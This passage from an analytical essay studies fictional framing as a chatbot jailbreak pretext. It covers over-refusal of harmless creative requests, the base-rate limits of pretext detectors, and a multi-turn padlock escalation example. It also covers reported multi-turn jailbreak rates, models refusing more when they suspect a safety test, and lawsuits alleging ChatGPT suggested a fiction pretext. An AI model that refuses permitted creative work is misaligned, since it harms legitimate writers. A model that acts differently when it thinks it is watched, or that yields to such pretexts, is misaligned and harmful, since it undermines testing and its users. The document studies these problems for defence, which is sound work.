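| All harmless prompts | 1.2% | 2.0% | 12.8% | 23.4% |

Three of the four models refused role play more often than harmless prompts in general. Qwen2-VL refused 17 of the 35 role-play prompts (48.6%), which is a small sample, but the rate is far above its rate for harmless prompts in general. All four models date from January 2025 or earlier, and Qwen2-VL specializes in images and DeepSeek-Coder in programming, so the worst figures probably don't apply to current chatbots.

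A second test placed 600 prompts in 30 invented settings. The researchers count each prompt as harmless within its setting, though many would be harmful outside it. This is easy to accept for magical combat but harder for content that would work just as well in reality, and someone judging only the content might call some of the models' refusals correct. DeepSeek-R1, the most willing model, fully answered an average of 70% of the first five prompts in each setting and 56% of all twenty. After the first prompt, however, the model no longer saw the description of the setting, only its own recent answers, which could explain some of the decline.

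Newer models still refuse harmless creative requests. Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026), in *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, asked current models to help design interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", and rejected them again when the researchers retried. Two came from a task about puzzles, one from a task about rule systems, and one from a task about continuing a story. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

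Koenitz and colleagues sometimes got past a refusal on a second attempt. In other cases, they had to add that the content was fictitious. They were telling the truth, but a pretext relies on the same statement.

Other models in the study treated an invitation to pretend as a factual question, an error Goffman calls misframing. Asked about a character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that it knew of no such game and didn't want to make up details. The researchers solved this by telling the models to act as narrative designers. Such a role could serve as a pretext, but here it just made the instruction clearer.

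A model may also agree to write a villain and then write the character poorly, a milder problem that refusal rates don't measure. Yi and colleagues found that a model's ranking in ordinary conversation poorly predicted how well it played villains, so a developer who measured only refusals and general chat quality could overlook the problem.

Researchers usually compare models by how often they refuse harmful and harmless prompts. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless borderline questions. We would expect this correlation if models differ more in how cautious they are than in how well they recognize harm.

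Models differ both in how often they refuse and in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) scored models on biology prompts with Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A perfect model would score 1, and one that refused at random would score 0. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. The prompts didn't specifically test fiction, but J would also suit a detector of pretexts, because the detector couldn't score well just by flagging more stories.

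### One hundred pretexts in 100,000 requests

Even a detector with a high J will raise mostly false alarms if pretexts are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests for fiction, of which 100 are pretexts, and the detector catches 80% of the pretexts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest requests, which gives it a J of 0.75. It flags 80 pretexts and 4,995 honest requests, so only about one flag in 63 is correct.

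The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a request is a pretext start at 1 to 999. A flag is 16 times as likely for a pretext as for an honest request (80% divided by 5%), so the odds rise to 16 to 999. The flag is strong evidence, but pretexts are so rare that a flagged request is still very probably honest. The factor of 16 would shrink if attackers learned to copy framings that look ordinary.

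Nobody has a good estimate of how many requests for fiction are pretexts, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Pretexts among 100,000 requests | Pretexts flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64.0% |

Test sets often contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. With that mix, 94% of this detector's flags would be correct, so a good test result can be very misleading about how well the detector would work in use.

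Catching more pretexts would hardly help. If a detector caught all 100 pretexts but still flagged 5% of honest requests, only 2% of its flags would be correct. To make half of the original detector's flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.08%. Confirming a rate that low would take many thousands of honest requests, far more than the 1,200 in FrameShield's reference set.

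Giarrusso and colleagues argue that missing an attack is worse than blocking a harmless prompt. That is probably true if you compare one attack with one harmless prompt, but here the detector would block 62 honest requests for every pretext it stopped.

### What to do about a flag

Refusing every flagged request would be worthwhile only if a successful pretext did more than about 62 times as much harm as refusing an honest writer. That is surely true when the request is about a pathogen, but surely not when it is about a common padlock. The developer should withhold the pathogen details from everyone anyway, whether or not a detector flags the request.

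A closer check is much easier to justify. The detector flags only 5,075 of 100,000 requests, including 80% of the pretexts, so it is practical for the developer to have a slower, more capable model read the answers to the flagged requests. If this second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 64 pretexts and about 250 honest requests, so about one flag in five would be correct.

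If both checks looked at the framing, their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a strange but honest story could mislead both. A second check would add more by looking at something different, such as whether the answer contains a working method. The story about the bread-baking burglar would then pass that check even if its framing had looked suspicious. A story that failed it could still go to the user with the method left out.

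The model could also ask a clarifying question. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), an evaluation that includes requests with unclear intent, counts this as a good response unless the model also refuses. For a flagged heist scene, the model might ask whether to focus on the thief's hands or the approaching guard. Answering takes an honest writer a few seconds and may lead to a better scene. The answer can't prove that the user is honest, but it gives the model something other than the lock to write about.

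Developers would have to be careful about adding up a user's flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, someone who sends 100 honest requests can expect about five flags. Someone who keeps revising one unusual story could get many more, because a detector that flags the first version will probably flag the next thirty. A developer that suspended accounts after a few flags would risk suspending many of its most devoted writers.

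## What happens when the frame changes during a conversation

A story can turn into something else over thirty messages, though someone who revises one story thirty times may be a devoted writer. A user might start with a story about a burglar and end up asking about a real lock, or ask about the real lock first, get a refusal, and return with a story about a burglar. A detector that checks only the latest message can't identify either shift.

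### Five turns with the padlock

Suppose the pretext story about the padlock unfolds over five turns instead of arriving in one prompt.

| Turn | What the user asks for | Change of frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A story about an old burglar and an apprentice | Upkeying, from ordinary talk to make-believe |
| 2 | A play that the burglar puts on for his friends, in which he teaches a class | Upkeying again, to a play inside the story |
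| 3 | More exact lines for the lesson | None |
| 4 | Whether the lesson would work on a real padlock | Downkeying through both layers at once |
| 5 | Help with a brass padlock that is still shut | None, since the talk is already about real locks |

The most obvious change comes at turn 4, but a careful novelist might also ask the question the user asks there. The model can answer it honestly by stepping out of the story and explaining that it left out the real method. By turn 5 the story is gone, and the user openly wants to open a lock.

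The model made its most important decision at turn 3, when the frame didn't change. Refusing at turn 5 works only if the model kept that lesson vague, because an accurate lesson would already have given the user the method. A more careful user would have stopped after turn 3 and tried the method in private, so a model that watches for downkeying will mostly catch people who come back because something went wrong. Catching them is still useful, because people who can't get instructions to work often need help with them.

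Now suppose the user starts with turn 5, gets a refusal, and then asks for a story about the same make of padlock. The story request would look ordinary on its own, but after the refusal it looks much more like a pretext. Honest users also respond to refusals by pointing out that their material is fiction, though, as Koenitz and colleagues did. The earlier request is therefore a good reason to leave the method out of the story, but not to refuse to write one.

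### Cisco's tests over several turns

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal story to describe tests by the network equipment company Cisco. Its researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. The headline also gives a success rate of 88%. The highest success rate in a report Cisco published in May was also 88%, but that figure was for a version of xAI's Grok and covered many subjects. The headline's figure therefore shouldn't be read as the success rate for questions about biological weapons.

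For their May report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also ran 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
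| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A model's resistance to single prompts poorly predicted its resistance in a longer exchange. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but more than twice as badly over several turns.

The gap between the two columns doesn't measure only the effect of the extra turns, though. An attacker with several turns can open with the single prompt, so extra turns shouldn't make the same request less likely to succeed. Yet attacks on all three of Amazon's models succeeded less often over several turns, by 26 to 35 percentage points. The two sets of attacks probably differed in what the attacker asked for or how. The rates are also per attack rather than per conversation. The average conversation contained almost five attacks, so the chance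 that a conversation produced at least one harmful answer could be higher than the rate shown.

Cisco sorts the longer attacks into five strategies. Role play had the highest average success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. The other three were misdirection through ambiguity, splitting a request into parts, and reframing a request after a refusal, as when the user asks first about the lock and then about the burglar. On average, then, slowly leading a model from a story to a real request was less effective than giving it a persona. But the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, because within every strategy the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

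Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, roughly halved its failures in multi-turn conversations but reduced failures on single prompts by less than a third. Reasoning may help the model detect from earlier turns where the conversation is heading, but Conley and Chang did not test the cause.

Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters that surround a finished product, and deliberately included many prompts that were hard to resist. It also sells protection for AI systems and uses the results to argue that companies need defenses outside the model.

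### When a companion's play turns serious

The frame can change during role play with a companion chatbot even when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. For *Beyond Her* (June 2026), Deng, Xie and colleagues interviewed 16 adults who used such companions. One began by venting to a character with a harsh personality. The character answered in kind, the exchange grew increasingly hostile, and the user stayed angry afterwards. He said the character remained "in my head" and made him blunter with real people. The insults were part of a game, but they left him with real anger, much as Bateson's filmgoer felt real terror at a spear on a screen.

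Sometimes the chatbot started the shift. One user complained that characters became sexual or suggestive when he wasn't looking for that. Another had started sexual conversations himself. The chatbot didn't limit them, and he said he had to be very careful not to take them further because "the system can give you anything".

Deng and colleagues then built their own site, with characters modeled on popular ones from Character.AI, and 102 people used it for a week. OpenAI's moderation tool screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked the ones it flagged. The researchers also grouped the participants by their answers to questionnaires on depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

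| Group | People | Exchanges flagged for any reason | Flagged for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three | 57 | 24% | 0.4% |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Lonely and anxious, moderately depressed | 10 | 11% | 0.4% |
| High on all three | 23 | 9% | 0.6% |

The people in the best mental health had by far the darkest conversations, mostly because of violence and harassment. These figures count exchanges rather than people, so a few people who enjoyed violent stories could have produced many of them. Even so, dark content was not a sign that someone was in trouble. Flags for self-harm also differed little between the groups. A model that stepped out of character whenever a scene turned violent would mostly interrupt people who were fine.

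Changes in mood may be more informative than the content of the play, but the evidence is thin. Depression scores fell in the two most depressed groups during the week of chatbot use. In the lonely and anxious group, they rose again during the next week, without the chatbot. That group had only ten people, the study had no comparison group, and the paper's test statistic for the rise doesn't match its reported significance level.

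This shows that a chatbot sometimes shifts the frame on a user, though none of it was a test of jailbreaks. Persona drift, the movement away from the default Assistant, might contribute to such shifts in long role play, but a model can also say something hurtful because its character is supposed to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. Their account of his conversations with ChatGPT is an allegation, and the case has not reached a verdict.

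According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and it had taken on the role of "confidant and therapist". Neither announced this change, which the parents say happened gradually as ChatGPT kept responding warmly and inviting him to go on.

The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death* reports the parents' claims that ChatGPT told Adam it could provide information about suicide for writing or world-building, and that he learned to get around its safeguards. If they are right, the model itself suggested the pretext. When a refusal lists its exceptions, the user learns which frame to claim next, and someone in distress may use that frame without having planned to deceive anyone.

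The complaint also alleges that Adam told ChatGPT about his intentions in plain words, and that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping the conversations. On that account, ChatGPT didn't need to spot subtle frame shifts. It should have disregarded any claim to be writing fiction once he had said in earnest that he was thinking of ending his life. The failure would have been not acting on the evidence, which better detection wouldn't fix.

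The parents blame some of this on OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that from May 2024 OpenAI told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm, but also never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed suicide. A model following these instructions could hardly step out of a story and refuse to go back to it.

OpenAI disputes that it is responsible. In a court filing, it pointed to Adam's violations of ChatGPT's rules as a potential cause of his death, according to Gizmodo. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it. The two sides are partly arguing about whether the user who gives a pretext is responsible for it, or the developer whose model accepts or even proposes it.

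At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and its users' mental health, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes *Raine*. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

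By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability.

One of the newer suits also involves a role that, according to the family, nobody asked for. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib also alleges that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

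### "This is only a test"

A test is also a frame. Goffman would call a fire drill a key, because everyone who leaves the building knows there is no fire. A developer's secret test of a model's safety is closer to a benign fabrication. A user who pretends to be running a test is using an exploitative fabrication, which is attractive for the same reason as a fictional pretext, since code that breaks into a computer works whether the user called it a test or a story.

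In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had got Claude to attack real organizations by claiming to work for a security firm running defensive tests.

A model can also start to suspect that it is being tested when nobody has mentioned a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (August 2026) examined whether the kind of test a model suspects matters. They gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that had been especially likely to make it think of testing. The model answered each request 500 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Another model then sorted the reasoning by whether it mentioned a test of the model's abilities, such as following complex instructions, or a test of what it would refuse.

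| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The model refuses much more often when it suspects a test of safety than when it suspects a test of ability, which makes sense because refusing is often the right response to a safety test, whereas an ability test calls for an answer. The most alarming requests could produce the same pattern by making a model both suspect a safety test and refuse. But the difference remained when Zhuang and Aranguri gave each request equal weight, with the model refusing 73.6% of the time when it suspected a safety test and 48.7% when it suspected an ability test.

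However, the model refused somewhat more often when it suspected a test of ability than when it mentioned no test. If other models also refuse more often when they suspect a test, published attack success rates will tend to be lower than the rates in ordinary use.

It is less clear that the suspicion causes the refusal. The researchers inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that hadn't mentioned it, and report that 10 of 11 sentences changed the model's behavior in the direction they had predicted. But the paper is inconsistent about that direction. In the results section, the sentences about safety tests make the model comply more, while in the discussion they make it refuse more. Two words may have been swapped by mistake, but until someone corrects the paper, it is safer to rely on the correlation.

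Another of their experiments suggests that a frame is hard to remove. They cut off the model's reasoning just before it mentioned a test, then let it continue from there. In 66% of cases the model came back to the same kind of test, usually within a sentence. So the frame seems to come from the request and the earlier reasoning, and deleting the remark that names it doesn't remove it. The main results come from one model and one set of requests. Earlier work on another model, Kimi K2.5, found that the remark itself mattered more.

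Telling a model that the situation is real may not help. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, when it replayed a cybersecurity test, telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Either the model didn't believe the statement or the belief made no difference to its behavior. A defense that relies on telling the model the game is over would be unreliable in either case.

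### Rereading the whole conversation

The most direct remedy is to have the model, or a second model, reread the whole conversation before each sensitive answer. It could check what information the user would have if the story were removed. After turn 3 of the padlock conversation, that might be complete instructions for opening a padlock, even if no single message had asked for them.

Rereading the whole conversation after every turn takes a lot of computation. If all turns are the same length, a conversation of 50 turns requires reading 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns in total, while checking after every tenth turn requires only 150. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of 50 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest story, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The real figure would be lower because successive checks would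 cover mostly the same text, but long stories would still be flagged more often than short ones. It would make more sense to reread when something changes, such as when the user asks whether a detail is true or returns with a story after a refusal.

Researchers have tested part of this. In the detection test by Giarrusso and colleagues, GPT-5 read all of a user's messages, but they didn't compare this with reading only the last message, so the test doesn't show how much the earlier messages helped. A better test would give a model the five padlock turns in different orders, along with long, honest stories in which the writer keeps stopping to check facts.

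Rereading one conversation doesn't help if the user splits the work between several chats or models, as the testers at Trajectory Labs did to get their exploit.

### Stepping out of character to ask

A model can also pause the story and speak as itself. This needn't ruin the game. Players of tabletop role-playing games do it all the time, and a chatbot would need only a line or two.

What the model should ask depends on who the user is likely to be. Asking the padlock user whether the story is really a story achieves little, because a thief will say yes, so OpenAI's rule against such questions seems right for pretexts. But a person who is becoming distressed in a role play has no reason to lie and may be relieved to be asked. To help that person, the model should ask whether they are all right.

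Nobody seems to have properly tested frame changes in companion role play. The closest evidence is the conversation in which Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a corrupt broker, but there the user's questions drew the model out of the role. To step out by itself, a model must first notice that it should. Activation capping doesn't help with this because it keeps the model near its default character but gives it no information about the user.

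A model would have to time its pauses well. Deng and colleagues found the most violent play among their healthiest users, so pausing at every fight would annoy the people who least needed it. Better cues would be a first-person remark about the user's own life in the middle of a fictional scene, or a sudden change in how the user writes.

### Agreed stop signals

People who play intense roles often agree on a stop signal beforehand. In some live role-playing games, where players act out their characters in person, "cut" ends the scene at once and "brake" means the others should ease off. Safewords do the same job in sexual role play. Players need a word that nobody can mistake for part of the play (a bracket, in Goffman's terms) because their characters may say "stop" or "no" in the scene.

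A companion app could easily offer this. The user who found his characters too suggestive could have typed one word or pressed a button instead of arguing with a character designed to be persistent. The model could also have its own signal, such as a fixed phrase or a change of color on the screen, that it would use only when speaking outside the story. Users would then know that an offer of help was meant for them and not for the character they were playing.

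A stop signal can make the model gentler, end a scene or bring the Assistant back, but it should never make the model more permissive. Otherwise a user could end the story with a safeword and claim that the serious part of the conversation had now begun, with different rules. Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by faking the signal, so the model can act on it every time without checking, which is true of very few other signals in a chat.

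Stop signals appear to be untested as a defense for language models, so how reliably a model would follow one after a hundred messages in character is unknown. Instead of relying on the model, a developer could have ordinary software end the scene when the user presses a stop button.

But a signal protects only someone who wants to stop. A jailbreaker never does, and a lonely or angry user may not want to when stopping would help most. The user whose character had made him angrier kept talking, even though he could have left at any time.
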